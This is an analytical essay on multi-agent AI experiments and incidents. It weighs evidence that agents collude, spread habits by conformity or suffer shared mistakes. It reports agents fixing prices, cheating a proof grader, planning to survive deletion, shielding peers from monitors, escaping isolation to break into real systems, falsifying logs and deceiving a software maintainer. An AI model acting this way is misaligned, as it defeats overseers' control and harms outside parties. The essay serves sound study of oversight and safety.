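To collude, agents must have a shared plan. A researcher can establish that they had one by showing that one agent proposed an act, another agreed, and both did their part, without knowing what the agents wanted or whether they wanted anything. A proposal alone isn't enough, since many offers to buy votes failed in the first study's Grok world.

Agents are colluding only if the operator has also forbidden what they plan to do. Otherwise they are just cooperating, which is usually why the operator runs several agents.

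The act must also depend on the agents' communication. If Anvil and Flora would both have robbed Genome anyway, an operator could not have prevented either theft by blocking their conversation on Wednesday.

In a case of conformity, Flora steals because others are stealing, without any agreement. Persuasion is harder to separate from collusion. If Anvil's story about the debt convinces Flora that it is only taking back its own money, Anvil has misled Flora and they share no forbidden plan. But if Anvil admits that taking the money would be theft and Flora agrees to help, persuasion has led to collusion.

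Agents that share a model can also make the same mistake separately, perhaps more often than one would expect. Suppose each of ten agents has a 20% chance of breaking a certain rule during the experiment, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them breaks it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 27%. In the remaining 62% of towns, at least two agents would break the same rule without communicating about it.

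Votes in the first study suggest how alike copies of one model can be. In the Claude world, which had ten copies of the model, 98% of votes were in favour. Agents in the mixed world, who came from four model families, disagreed much more. Emergence AI found that close to 55% of their votes were in favour, the level below which the company speaks of gridlock. The Gemini world, also ten copies of one model, fell between the two, which suggests that sharing a model doesn't guarantee agreement.

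| Explanation | What the log would show | If the agents could not communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | A proposal, an acceptance and matching acts | The joint act disappears |
| Persuasion | One agent's argument or false story, then the others' acts | Only the persuader might still act |
| Conformity | Acts that follow other agents' acts, with no agreement | It continues if agents can still see what others do |
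| The same mistake made separately | Similar acts and no relevant messages | It is as common as before |

### Getting around restrictions together

Angelo opens in Semafor with the general claim that agents can "team up" against restrictions, but doesn't name a town, rule or message. 杨 covers the same results at greater length and mentions lying and stealing, but doesn't describe any two agents breaking a rule together.

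If Emergence World 2 kept the first study's tools, an agent could commit much of the possible misconduct alone, such as stealing, punching or starting a fire. Finding two thieves in the same town would therefore be weak evidence that they worked together. Acts that need several agents, such as amending the constitution, would be better evidence.

Agents that work together to escape a restriction may still be acting legitimately. If seven agents vote to repeal a tax, for example, they are following the town's procedure. The vote would be collusion only if the operator had forbidden the change and the agents had arranged their votes beforehand. Without knowing which rule the agents evaded and what they wrote to one another first, a reader can't distinguish collusion from conformity or separate mistakes.

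### The private language

More public information is available about the agents' language than about their other behaviours. Observers of Emergence World 2 could not understand about half of the messages in the Gemini and GPT worlds, but they understood nearly all of those in the Qwen and Mistral worlds.

Agents can develop a shorthand without intending to hide anything. The textbook chapter *Emergent Behavior in Multi-LLM Systems* (2026) covers how small exchanges between agents produce conventions across a whole population. Suppose Flora writes "the Thursday problem" for a shortage of credits, and a neighbour repeats it because it is shorter than the explanation. After a week the whole town may be using the phrase, and an observer who missed the first conversation won't know what it means.

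If agents used a language to hide what they were doing, they would use it more in whispers than in public speech, and more when discussing thefts than harmless topics. Ordinary shorthand should also appear in public, and should be most common for whatever the agents discuss most. Emergence AI's logs distinguish whispers from public speech, so the company could compare how often the language appears in each. The Mistral world's "The ledger remembers" would be an odd slogan for agents hiding their actions, because it implies that those actions stay on record.

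Some of the messages may also mean very little. In the first study, before any attacks, Emergence AI described the Gemini world as one of "shared hallucination". Its agents had dense philosophical exchanges and kept up elaborate stories that didn't match the state of the town. If Gemini's agents talked the same way in Emergence World 2, that may be why observers failed to understand some of the messages.

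La Nación reported that the agents invented the language to exclude humans. If that is correct, it counts against the innocent reading. A message in which one agent suggests a term so that observers can't follow would be evidence for it. Even that would be collusion only if the operator had required the agents to write plainly. Based on what is public, the language looks more like a convention the agents picked up from one another than something they plotted.

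### Hiding their activities

According to 杨, the researchers said that agents in Emergence World 2 tried to conceal their activities after the shock events. 杨 doesn't specify whom the agents were hiding from or in which town this happened. Only concealment from the operator bears on the guardrails. An agent that has just received a phishing message has good reason to keep its plans and balance from strangers, and agents might also hide things from a neighbour that competes with them for credits.

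An agent that hides its own theft is deceiving others, but collusion would require two agents to agree on a cover story. For instance, Anvil might ask Flora to tell the others that the two of them spent Thursday at the library. This should be fairly easy to check, because the log would contain the request, Flora's answer and both agents' movements on Thursday. If Emergence AI has found an exchange like this, publishing it would support the claim of collusion better than any statistic about the language.

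### Plans to survive deletion

杨 doesn't say in which Emergence World 2 town the agents explored ways to survive a shutdown, and "explored" could mean anything from a conversation to a serious attempt.

If the town's economy still worked as it had in the first study, the agents had spent the whole experiment trying not to run out of energy and die. A rumour of shutdown would very likely have led them to talk about survival. Such talk would count as evading a guardrail only if the operator had forbidden it, but resisting a shutdown could count even without such a ban.

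Agents in these towns can also make elaborate plans that fail. In the mixed world of the first study, the agents filed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked it as implemented. The survivors spent several days preparing. They adopted a welcome protocol, and two of them published a letter to Lux titled "Your Arrival Changes Everything". Lux never appeared, but someone who read only the agents' messages might have concluded that they had succeeded in creating a new agent.

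A study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz is more worrying because its agents did more than talk. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports that they used various tactics to keep other agents from being deleted, even when this conflicted with their assigned task. Nobody had told them to do this. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the study, pointed out that companies are rapidly deploying systems in which AI monitors AI. Song wrote that "the entire oversight architecture breaks" if the monitor protects the agent it should report.

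A monitor can keep quiet to protect another agent without colluding with it, and that agent may never find out. Axios gives no rates and describes no agreement between the agents. The study is therefore evidence that an agent may depart from its task in a way that benefits another agent. That would make joint plans easier to form, but the study doesn't show that the agents formed any.

Critics proposed innocent explanations. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said models learn from human data and humans protect one another by default, so the apparent loyalty may be imitation. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, preferred the view that "models are just doing weird things". The models may also have recognised that they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team had never claimed the models were genuinely motivated to protect their peers,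 and that "peer-preservation" was a name for the outcome.

Potter's reply is a good defence of the term "peer-preservation", but it wouldn't work for "collusion". One agent preserves another if its actions cause the other to survive. Collusion also requires an agreement, so the outcome alone can't show whether agents colluded. Agents don't always protect one another, and in Emergence World 2 some voted to "kill" a neighbour.

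### Trading agents that fixed prices

A simulated market provides better evidence that agents will make shared plans. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes auctions held over eight rounds with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Each agent's only goal was to maximise its total profit. Agents could see past trades but not their competitors' current bids, and they could choose to message each other. The prompt did not suggest that they coordinate.

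Agents on every model tested used the messages to propose minimum prices, and some sellers agreed to take turns winning. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the logs and rated how illegal the conduct was, out of ten. Grok 4 was rated seven or higher in 75% of its games, compared with 71% for DeepSeek R1, 57% for Qwen-3 235B, 47% for Mistral Medium 3, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o. Grok 3 Beta had the lowest share of the thirteen models, at 19%.

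Grok 4 and Grok 3 Beta behaved differently despite coming from the same company, so a model's maker is a poor guide to how it will behave. Models that reason at length before answering often scored higher than others from the same company. DeepSeek R1 scored 71% and DeepSeek V3 scored 26%, while o4-mini scored 62% and GPT-4o scored 23%. Models that plan better may also be better at planning with others, though Grok 3 Mini, which also reasoned at length, scored only 30%.

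These percentages probably overstate the number of working cartels. o3 gave a score of nine to agents that had only made repeated appeals to their fellow sellers, which doesn't show that the others agreed. It was also judging its own games, in which its share was 51%. But at least some agreements seem to have been real. o3's notes on one game describe a pact between an agent running on GPT-4o and another seller to take turns winning rounds. In another game, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the sellers had pushed the price from 66 to 83.

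The set-up may have encouraged this. The prompt told the agents that each was solely an "execution algorithm" and that another system handled the risk checks, which could suggest that they didn't need to consider whether their actions were legal. The sellers also had a single goal and a way to talk to each other, which left them little to discuss except prices.

Price-fixing is illegal for human traders, but these agents' operator hadn't forbidden it. The experiment shows that agents will make a shared plan nobody asked for, but not that they would do so when explicitly forbidden. The post leaves that test to future work.

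In games where sellers could not message other sellers and buyers could not message other buyers, some agents still made deals, but with the other side of the market. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* lists four such cases that o3 scored at nine or ten. In one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4 told a buyer, "This coordination has been profitable for both of us." These cases are hard to interpret, since a buyer and a seller normally have to agree on a price. The post gives no collusion rate for these games, so it doesn't show how much the block reduced collusion.

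### Mathematics agents that cheated and objected

In Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 mathematics agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the operator told the agents that their proofs must be genuine and that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit. One agent's trick for fooling the automatic grader still spread among the agents.

According to DeepMind's breakdown, reported in Import AI, nine agents ignored the ban, five hesitated and then cheated too, 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed anything wrong. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, almost two-thirds refused to use it.

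The 14 cheating agents broke an explicit rule, and they could learn the trick from one another without agreeing on anything. The platform put every successful submission, including the first false proof to pass the grader, in a library that all the agents could read. Agents passed the trick on in messages only later. Import AI describes no pact to cheat together, and the cheating agents were competing for the same problems, because a problem disappeared from the list once any agent received credit for it.

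The agents that changed their minds did so because honest work was no longer rewarded. Some worked on a genuine proof only to see a cheating agent claim the problem with a fraction of the effort. Others saw false proofs pass and concluded that the threat of getting no credit would not be enforced. "Conformity" isn't quite the right word for this either, since most of the group was not cheating.

The agents that objected tried several ways to stop the cheating. One filed bug reports and refused to prove anything more until the organisers restored integrity. Another complained on the public message board that the whole conference was "a sham". A third suspected that the experiment was really a test of alignment but still demanded that the organisers take away the cheating agents' credit. These efforts failed because nobody was reading the feedback channel during the run and the agents couldn't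 remove a false proof from the library. Even some of the agents that had cheated reported the flaw and suggested fixes.

Had DeepMind switched off the agents' messages, it would have silenced much of the protest, while the library went on spreading the trick.

### "Collude" or "social pressure"

The public evidence from Emergence World 2 supports Bloomberg's phrase "social pressure" better than Semafor's word "collude". In the vote to "kill" a neighbour, agents accepted what others told them and acted on it, and the shorthand seems to have spread by imitation. 杨 adds that, according to the researchers, the agents adapted as they interacted, which also fits "social pressure". Neither Semafor's opening claim nor 杨's account includes an exchange in which two agents agreed to do something forbidden and then did it, and at least one would be needed to support "collude".

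The claim may still be true. The trading agents readily made joint plans, and Import AI reports that OpenAI's agents, outside any simulation, used a public wiki to share ways around their restrictions. Emergence AI has the full logs and may have found similar exchanges in its towns. "Social pressure" also doesn't explain the concealment or the plans to survive deletion.

The most informative comparison would put the same agents through the same attacks with messaging switched off. Emergence AI could copy a town just before an attack and let the agents communicate in only some of the copies. Its platform can also turn off the live weather and news so they wouldn't differ between copies.

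All messaging would have to be off, including whispers, billboard posts and shared memories, because some of the trading agents found other partners when only part of the channel was closed. It should also be off only briefly, perhaps for a day, because a long silence would change much more than the agents' ability to collude. They may depend on talking to win grants and stay alive.

If agents in the silent towns broke the rule just as often, they were probably making the same mistake separately. If they stopped, communication mattered, but agents might have persuaded one another rather than colluded, so the researchers would have to look for an agreement in the messages from the other towns. They could also run a third group of towns in which agents could see what their neighbours did but not talk to them. If agents still broke the rule together there, but stopped when they couldn't see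 one another either, that would point to conformity.

One talking town and one silent one wouldn't be enough. If agents evade a rule in half of all towns, whether or not they can talk, there is a 25% chance that they evade it only in the talking town, which would look like proof that messages matter. With ten towns of each kind, if agents evaded the rule in ten of the 20 and messaging made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that at least eight of those ten were talking towns.

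Emergence AI should also compare the damage agents do when they collude with the damage they do separately. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies both whether agents can collaborate in financial fraud and how collaboration amplifies the risk. If colluding agents steal no more in total than they would have separately, their operator would gain little by blocking messages between agents, and would lose the warnings that honest agents send.

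## How each model handled the attacks

杨's summary of Bloomberg's account of Emergence World 2 doesn't show which models' agents fell for phishing or disinformation, warned their neighbours, or joined in getting round a rule. Emergence AI's report may well break the results down by model. Without that breakdown, outsiders can say only a little about each model, and most of it concerns language.

The first study has much more detailed results for each model. But it used older models and none of the new attacks, so it shows how these model families behaved when the researchers weren't trying to deceive them.

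### The models in Emergence World 2

An online copy of Emergence AI's code repository shows that the company planned five worlds for its second season: one mixed, and one each for newer versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT. The plan changed. Semafor counted eight worlds, and the plan left out Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, which Nitta mentioned to JDN a week after the experiment began. If Emergence AI added these three model families before the launch, it may also have swapped some versions. Angelo refers to "frontier models" in Semafor, which would fit the planned list, but Emergence AI also used that phrase for the small, cheap models in the first study.

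The table therefore lists the announced versions, and Emergence AI may have run others. The figures for unreadable messages and the report that the Grok world ended early come from the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web.

| World in Emergence World 2 | Version announced | Messages that observers could not follow | How the world ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Up to about 55% | Not found |
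| GPT | GPT 5.4 | About 50% | Not found |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 | Over 40% | Not found |
| DeepSeek | None | About 20% | Not found |
| Qwen | None | Under 5% | Not found |
| Mistral | None | Under 5% | Not found |
| Grok | Grok 4.2 Reasoning | Not found | Before the halfway point |
| Mixed (probably the eighth world) | Several models | Not found | Not found |

If the table had columns for falling for attacks, warning neighbours and joint evasion, every row would read "not found".

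The Grok world ended early, so its agents can't have faced the shock events of the second half. They had fewer chances to fall for a phishing message than agents in a town that lasted 16 days, and a low total of successful attacks would be weak evidence of good judgment. The share of received attacks that succeeded would be a fairer measure.

Observers couldn't read some of the messages in the Gemini, GPT and Claude worlds of Emergence World 2. Some of these might have been warnings, so any count of warnings there is probably too low. Researchers could instead infer warnings from how agents behaved afterwards. If one agent fell for a fake bank message on Monday and its neighbours all ignored the same message on Tuesday, someone probably warned them.

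The Qwen and Mistral worlds should be the easiest to check, because observers could follow nearly everything in them. The Mistral agents' favourite phrase, "The ledger remembers", might have been useful during a disinformation campaign if it led agents to test accusations against the ledger, but an agent can repeat the phrase without opening the ledger.

Any ranking of the models that readers remember probably comes from the first study. *Emergence coverage*, Emergence AI's list of press stories about itself, includes a Fortune headline from May that called Claude the safest and a VICE headline from June about a model that "destroyed everything" in four days. The Guardian, Bloomberg and Science headlines it lists about Emergence World 2 don't name any model.

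### The first study as a baseline

The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's May post on the first study, and the lies are those the company could confirm against its records.

| World in the first study | Crimes | Crimes per agent per day | Agents alive at the end, out of ten | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 4.6 | 10 | 5 |
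| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | At least 4.6 | 0, after about four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | At least 0.03 | 0, within seven days | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | At least 2.3 | 3 | 12 |

The third column gives the number of crimes divided by ten agents and by the number of days the world lasted. Figures are marked "at least" where agents died along the way, because dividing by all ten understates the rate per living agent.

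On these figures, Grok's and Gemini's agents committed crimes at about the same pace in the first study, though Angelo's Fortune headline singled out Grok. Crimes in the Gemini world rose at a nearly constant rate, which would put the count at about 182 by the end of the fourth day, one fewer than Grok's total. Gemini's count kept rising because its agents stayed alive.

Agents die only from lack of energy or by a vote, so Grok's agents could not have killed one another by punching. Crime may have distracted them from recharging, or theft may have left some of them unable to pay for it. Gemini's agents had the same problem, but all ten survived.

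### What a low crime count leaves out

GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes in the whole first study, but they did very little else, so the crime count alone is a poor measure of how well their town did. According to Emergence AI's paper, they cast no votes, although proposals did reach the floor, and they published 12 posts in total, compared with 249 in the Claude world. They declared one relationship out of a possible 90. They all died because they didn't do what was needed to get energy.

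A group like this would also do well on a phishing test that contained only fake messages. An agent that never acts on its messages can't be tricked by one, but it also won't pay a real invoice or pass on a real warning. To tell caution from inactivity, researchers have to include honest requests and check that the agent acts on those while refusing the fake ones.

The first study's Gemini world, by contrast, had 683 crimes, but all ten agents survived. They also added 12 articles to their constitution and declared more relationships than the agents in any other world, so the town was functioning, unlike GPT-5-mini's. Across these five worlds, the number of crimes was almost useless for predicting whether the agents survived.

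The crime count also leaves out false statements, which matter more for an experiment on disinformation. Besides the lies about credits, Emergence AI confirmed three false claims about the state of the world in the first study. In the Gemini world, an agent denied a theft it had committed. In the mixed world, an agent announced that a proposal had passed when the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier, and there was a claim about an agent that didn't exist. Checking the town's records would have exposed all three. The Claude world had no crimes and none of these three false claims, but it had the most confirmed lies overall.

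### Claude's 98% approval

In the first study, Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour, well into the range Emergence AI regards as rubber-stamping.

That could be dangerous if, for example, someone proposed to delete Flora because of a false story about theft. The motion would need six votes besides the proposer's own. If each of the other nine agents approved 98% of proposals regardless of their content, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time. With the roughly 55% approval rate of the first study's quarrelsome mixed world, it would pass about 36% of the time.

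This calculation depends heavily on agents voting for proposals "regardless of their content", which the 98% doesn't establish. The Claude world's new articles covered topics such as a tax on inactivity and standards for testable claims, and the agents may have voted for them because they were good ideas. Agents could also lobby one another before a vote, so proposers may have dropped ideas with little support before the objections could appear in the vote count.

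The percentage also ignores abstentions. Ten agents voting on 58 proposals could have cast 580 votes, or 522 without the proposers' automatic votes. They cast 332, between 57% and 64% of the possible total. When a proposal needs approval from 70% of all agents, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Some agents may have abstained because they disliked a proposal and preferred not to say so, while others may have been busy elsewhere in town.

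The approval rate is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure gullibility. That would require comparing how often Claude's agents approve proposals based on lies with how often they approve similar proposals based on the truth. A group that approves 98% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones judges them very well, but its overall approval rate will still be close to 98% if almost all the proposals are sound. Emergence World 2 made this comparison possible by putting false information into the towns. Counting its Claude agents' votes separately for the two kinds of proposal would be more informative than the first study's overall percentage.

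### Normative drift

No agent in the first study's Claude world committed a crime. Emergence AI reported that Claude agents in the same study's mixed world took up intimidation and theft. The company calls this normative drift, meaning that agents adopt the looser standards of those around them.

The idea is plausible because the text a model reads changes during the run, even though the model itself doesn't. If Kade, the risk researcher, keeps reading that its neighbours steal and face few consequences, theft may start to look like an ordinary way to get credits. A safety test that runs a model alone or only with copies of itself would miss this effect.

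The evidence that mixed company affected Claude agents' behavior is very thin, however. The mixed world had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, which together took 8,168 actions. Three of these broke the rules, all of them Kade's. Kade had the same job in the Claude world and broke no rules there, so the job alone doesn't explain the difference. But only one of the twelve Claude agents across the two worlds broke a rule. If company made no difference and each of the twelve was equally likely to be the offender, there would still be a one in six chance that the offender was in the mixed world.

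The paper compares how often each model broke the rules in the two settings, as a share of all actions:

| Model in the first study | Share in its own world | Share in the mixed world | Its agents in the mixed world | Their violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 | 3 |

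Grok's agents changed by far the most, and in the opposite direction. They broke the rules about a tenth as often when surrounded by other models, so neighbours can apparently improve an agent's behaviour as well as corrupt it.

Emergence AI attributes Grok's improvement to a surrounding "low-violation majority", but later praises the Claude pair for doing research despite exposure to a "high-violation majority" in the same town. The first description is right by headcount, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. But Claude's agents also lived among this mostly law-abiding majority, and it is unclear why that should have made one of them, Kade, worse. Perhaps agents copy their most conspicuous neighbours rather than typical ones. That would explain Kade's behaviour but not that of Grok's agents, which had the same conspicuous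 neighbours. Unless Emergence AI specifies in advance whom an agent will copy, normative drift can explain almost any result.

Lying doesn't fit the pattern either. Claude's agents told 18 confirmed lies in their own world, but the two in the mixed world told none, even though Gemini's agents there told ten of the twelve confirmed lies. The drop may be due to chance, since there were only two agents and lies tend to come in bursts, but three violations by one agent aren't much stronger evidence for the pattern.

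Kade's conduct has other possible explanations. An agent that has lost credits to thieves may steal because it is poor or wants to get even, without having changed its view of theft. Emergence AI could separate these explanations from drift by placing Claude agents with equally low funds in two towns, one with thieving neighbours and one with honest ones. It could also vary the number of thieves from none to eight. If drift is real, Claude's agents should break more rules as the number rises.

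The Claude pair also did things in the mixed world unrelated to their neighbours' crimes. On the twelfth day, Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 tool calls, with four predictions and a probability for each, and cited earlier work by Kade. Lovely also laid 47 bricks in a monument to the dead.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

Emergence AI ran each world of the first study several times but published figures from one representative run, without the range across runs. The gap between Gemini and the mixed world is solid if Gemini's total varied only between 650 and 700, but it could easily close or reverse if the total varied between 200 and 900. The May post and the paper on this study disagree in places, possibly because they draw on different runs. The post reports that the Claude world voted more than any other, while the paper reports that the mixed world did. The post also places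 the mixed world's approval rate in the healthy range and praises its debates, but the paper puts the rate on the edge of gridlock.

Some of Claude's advantage in the first study may come from using a larger model. Emergence AI chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of other models to save money, and it describes the comparison as one between models in matching price tiers. But it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though Anthropic also sold a smaller model, Haiku. For Emergence World 2, the company announced Opus, which is larger than Sonnet. If it did run Opus, any change in Claude's conduct between the studies could come from the model's size, its newer training or the attacks.

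The ten agents in each town provide less evidence than ten independent agents would, because they share a model, talk all day and respond to one another's acts. For *n* agents whose conduct has an average correlation of *r*, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent observations is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Ten agents count as about five when *r* is 0.1, and as fewer than two when *r* is 0.5.

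In the first study's mixed world, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, set 53 of the town's 55 fires. Anchor, the conflict mediator, also ran on Gemini but committed only three violations. Emergence AI writes that violation rates follow the model and not the role, which is hard to reconcile with such different behavior from three Gemini agents. The mixed world might have been peaceful if Flora and Mira had never met. It probably looked calmer near the end because seven agents, including Mira, had died by then, although the paper suggests that the town may have developed some restraint.

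Google DeepMind's mathematics agents are another example of this difficulty. In the run that Import AI describes, 14 of 100 Gemini agents cheated after one agent discovered the trick. Without that discovery the number might have been zero, so it would be misleading to say that 14% of Gemini agents cheat.

Emergence AI responds to such doubts by saying that the broad pattern of each world in the first study held across repeated runs, even though the numbers changed. That is a good answer to the worry about luck. If Grok's town collapsed every time and Claude's never did, chance is a poor explanation, and since only the model differed between towns, the model very likely made the difference in that simulation. This doesn't show whether the same would happen in real work. Emergence AI makes "no statistical claims about model rankings" and presents its observations as illustrations rather than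 causal claims about the models.

The company doesn't always follow its own caution. When it defines the crime indicator in the paper, it attributes a high count under identical rules to the model, not the environment. This causal claim is reasonable for whole towns, but much weaker for small differences, such as Claude's zero crimes compared with GPT-5-mini's two, or for anything that depends on two agents in a mixed world.

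Emergence AI can't give the same reply for Emergence World 2, because it ran each world only once. Suppose each of seven single-model towns had a 20% chance of dying out early, whatever model it ran on. The chance that at least one would die out early is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%, and its model would look like the worst of the seven. Grok's town in Emergence World 2 could have died out early through bad luck, but a town run on an older and smaller Grok model also died out in the first study, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

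## What the findings mean for companies that run several agents

A company could reasonably ignore Emergence World 2 because the simulated town is nothing like an office. An agent that files expense claims doesn't have to earn its survival and has no tool for arson. A company also runs agents to get a particular piece of work done, whereas the towns in the first study had no overall goal. Emergence AI explained in May that only the individual agents had goals, which were linked to their roles.

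Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute raised a similar objection to a different set of tests, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking task. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and calling this "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind it. The same objection applies to arson in a simulated town whose designers gave agents the means to commit it.

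Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI systems, was more worried by the same tests. Agents built on several developers' models kept doing things their operators hadn't authorised when doing so looked useful, even though the developers have a strong financial incentive to prevent this. He and Mitchell may both be right, because Mitchell's explanation of why the agents were hacking doesn't address his concern about whom they hacked.

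The towns are poor evidence of how often office agents would misbehave. They are better evidence of how a false claim or a bad habit gets from one agent to another, because that depends on features that offices share:

| In the towns | In a company | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read one another's messages | Agents hand work to one another by message | Yes |
| Agents keep diaries and records for the whole run | Agents keep customer notes and supplier files | Yes, and a company's records may last for years |
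| Agents act on a neighbour's word | Each agent builds on the previous agent's output | Yes, perhaps more strongly, since colleagues have less reason to compete |
| A mixed world has models from several companies | Firms buy agents from several vendors | Partly, since the evidence for normative drift is thin |
| An agent without energy dies | No counterpart | No |
| Agents have tools for theft and arson | Agents have tools for paying money and deleting files | Only in that a harmful tool is within reach |
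| Agents vote to delete a neighbour | An administrator decides | No |

Companies can also turn agents into rivals by accident. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents to work on the same software with slightly different instructions, such as to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop one another, and some escalated to sabotage, even though they had no credits to steal or library to burn. Two managers could create the same situation by giving their agents contradictory orders.

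### What agents have done on real systems

In July 2026, a large group of agents did on real computers what Angelo's headline describes. OpenAI was testing several models on a very difficult set of hacking tasks and meant the agents to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls that isolated them, found ways to communicate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

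Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work.

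These agents gave one another assignments and carried them out. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents had a shared plan and were acting outside the limits their operator had set, so this is much better evidence of collusion than anything made public from Emergence World 2.

The attack also involved social pressure. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at its height quickly joined in, although agents recognised in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

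The 90% figure doesn't apply to agents in general. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never found the board. As Anderson points out, those that did were probably already looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them easier to recruit. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

The difficulty of the work drove the agents' behavior. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Office work can create similar pressure. If a manager tells an agent to clear every invoice by Friday and one matches no order, the agent can finish the job only by doing something it shouldn't. Companies therefore need to accept it when an agent reports that it couldn't complete a task.

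OpenAI also had several chances to notice. One of its teams saw agents using the board in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The people leading the response to an early July outage didn't know the board existed. Their repairs accidentally wiped it, and the agents built another within days.

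Wijk and colleagues also found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsification was small in scale, and when the agents gave a motive in their reasoning, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, a company can rely on its logs as evidence only if the agents they cover can't alter what goes into them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

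Those percentages are unreliable because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents used its accounts and materials. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had also given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs set the task up incorrectly, which made it seem impossible to solve as intended.

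In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this incident, OpenAI's and others all lacked monitoring.

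Hacking tests are very different from office tasks such as handling expense claims. The six agents in *Agents of Chaos*, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, did something closer to office work, using email and files. Nobody asked them to hack anything, and they didn't have to earn their survival. They still obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In one of the eleven published cases, an agent disabled its own email to keep a stranger's secret, as it had agreed to do.

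The researchers ran the agents on OpenClaw, software that isn't meant for use by several people at once, and ignored its security advice. They also gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines. A company could therefore avoid some of these failures by following the security advice, though it's unclear how many. The AI company TinyFish cites the researcher Yonatan Belinkov, who asked in the magazine Science whether such failures come from engineering problems that can be fixed or from something inherent in autonomous systems.

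### Emergence AI's remedy and its business

After the first study, Emergence AI's Nitta told Verdict's Shivam Mishra that "no amount of model-level guardrails" would keep such systems predictable over time. Nitta wants language models to work inside a structure that can "provably and with mathematical certainty constrain actions".

Emergence AI sells agent systems to businesses, and Nitta mentioned pilot projects in the semiconductor industry that use formal specifications. The company therefore sells a solution to the problem it describes, which is a reason to examine its claims carefully, though they could still be correct.

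The first half of it holds up well. According to TinyFish, Anthropic argued in April 2026 that safeguards in the model alone can't secure agents, even though it sells models. *Agents of Chaos* supports the same conclusion, since its agents ran on capable commercial models and still failed in ways that restricting their permissions would have prevented.

The second half, that companies need mathematically verified limits, has much less evidence to support it, because every town in the first study had the same gates. The May post reports, as an early sign of trouble, that agents recognised that other worlds existed and tried to interact with them. This surprised the researchers, but it doesn't show that the agents broke through a software limit.

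Nitta advises companies to start with narrow uses, clear permissions and few tools, keep people involved, monitor the agents, and test them over long periods alongside agents from other vendors. These are ordinary precautions that don't require a proof, unlike the theory. The advice to keep people involved is in some tension with Emergence AI's paper, which rejects continuous human oversight as a remedy because it slows the whole system to human speed. The two positions are compatible if people approve only a few important actions.

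### What a proof can guarantee

Suppose a company wants a formal proof that its gate never releases a payment above $5,000 without a manager's approval. For every payment *p* that the gate releases, the specification requires

amount(*p*) ≤ 5,000 or approved(*p*).

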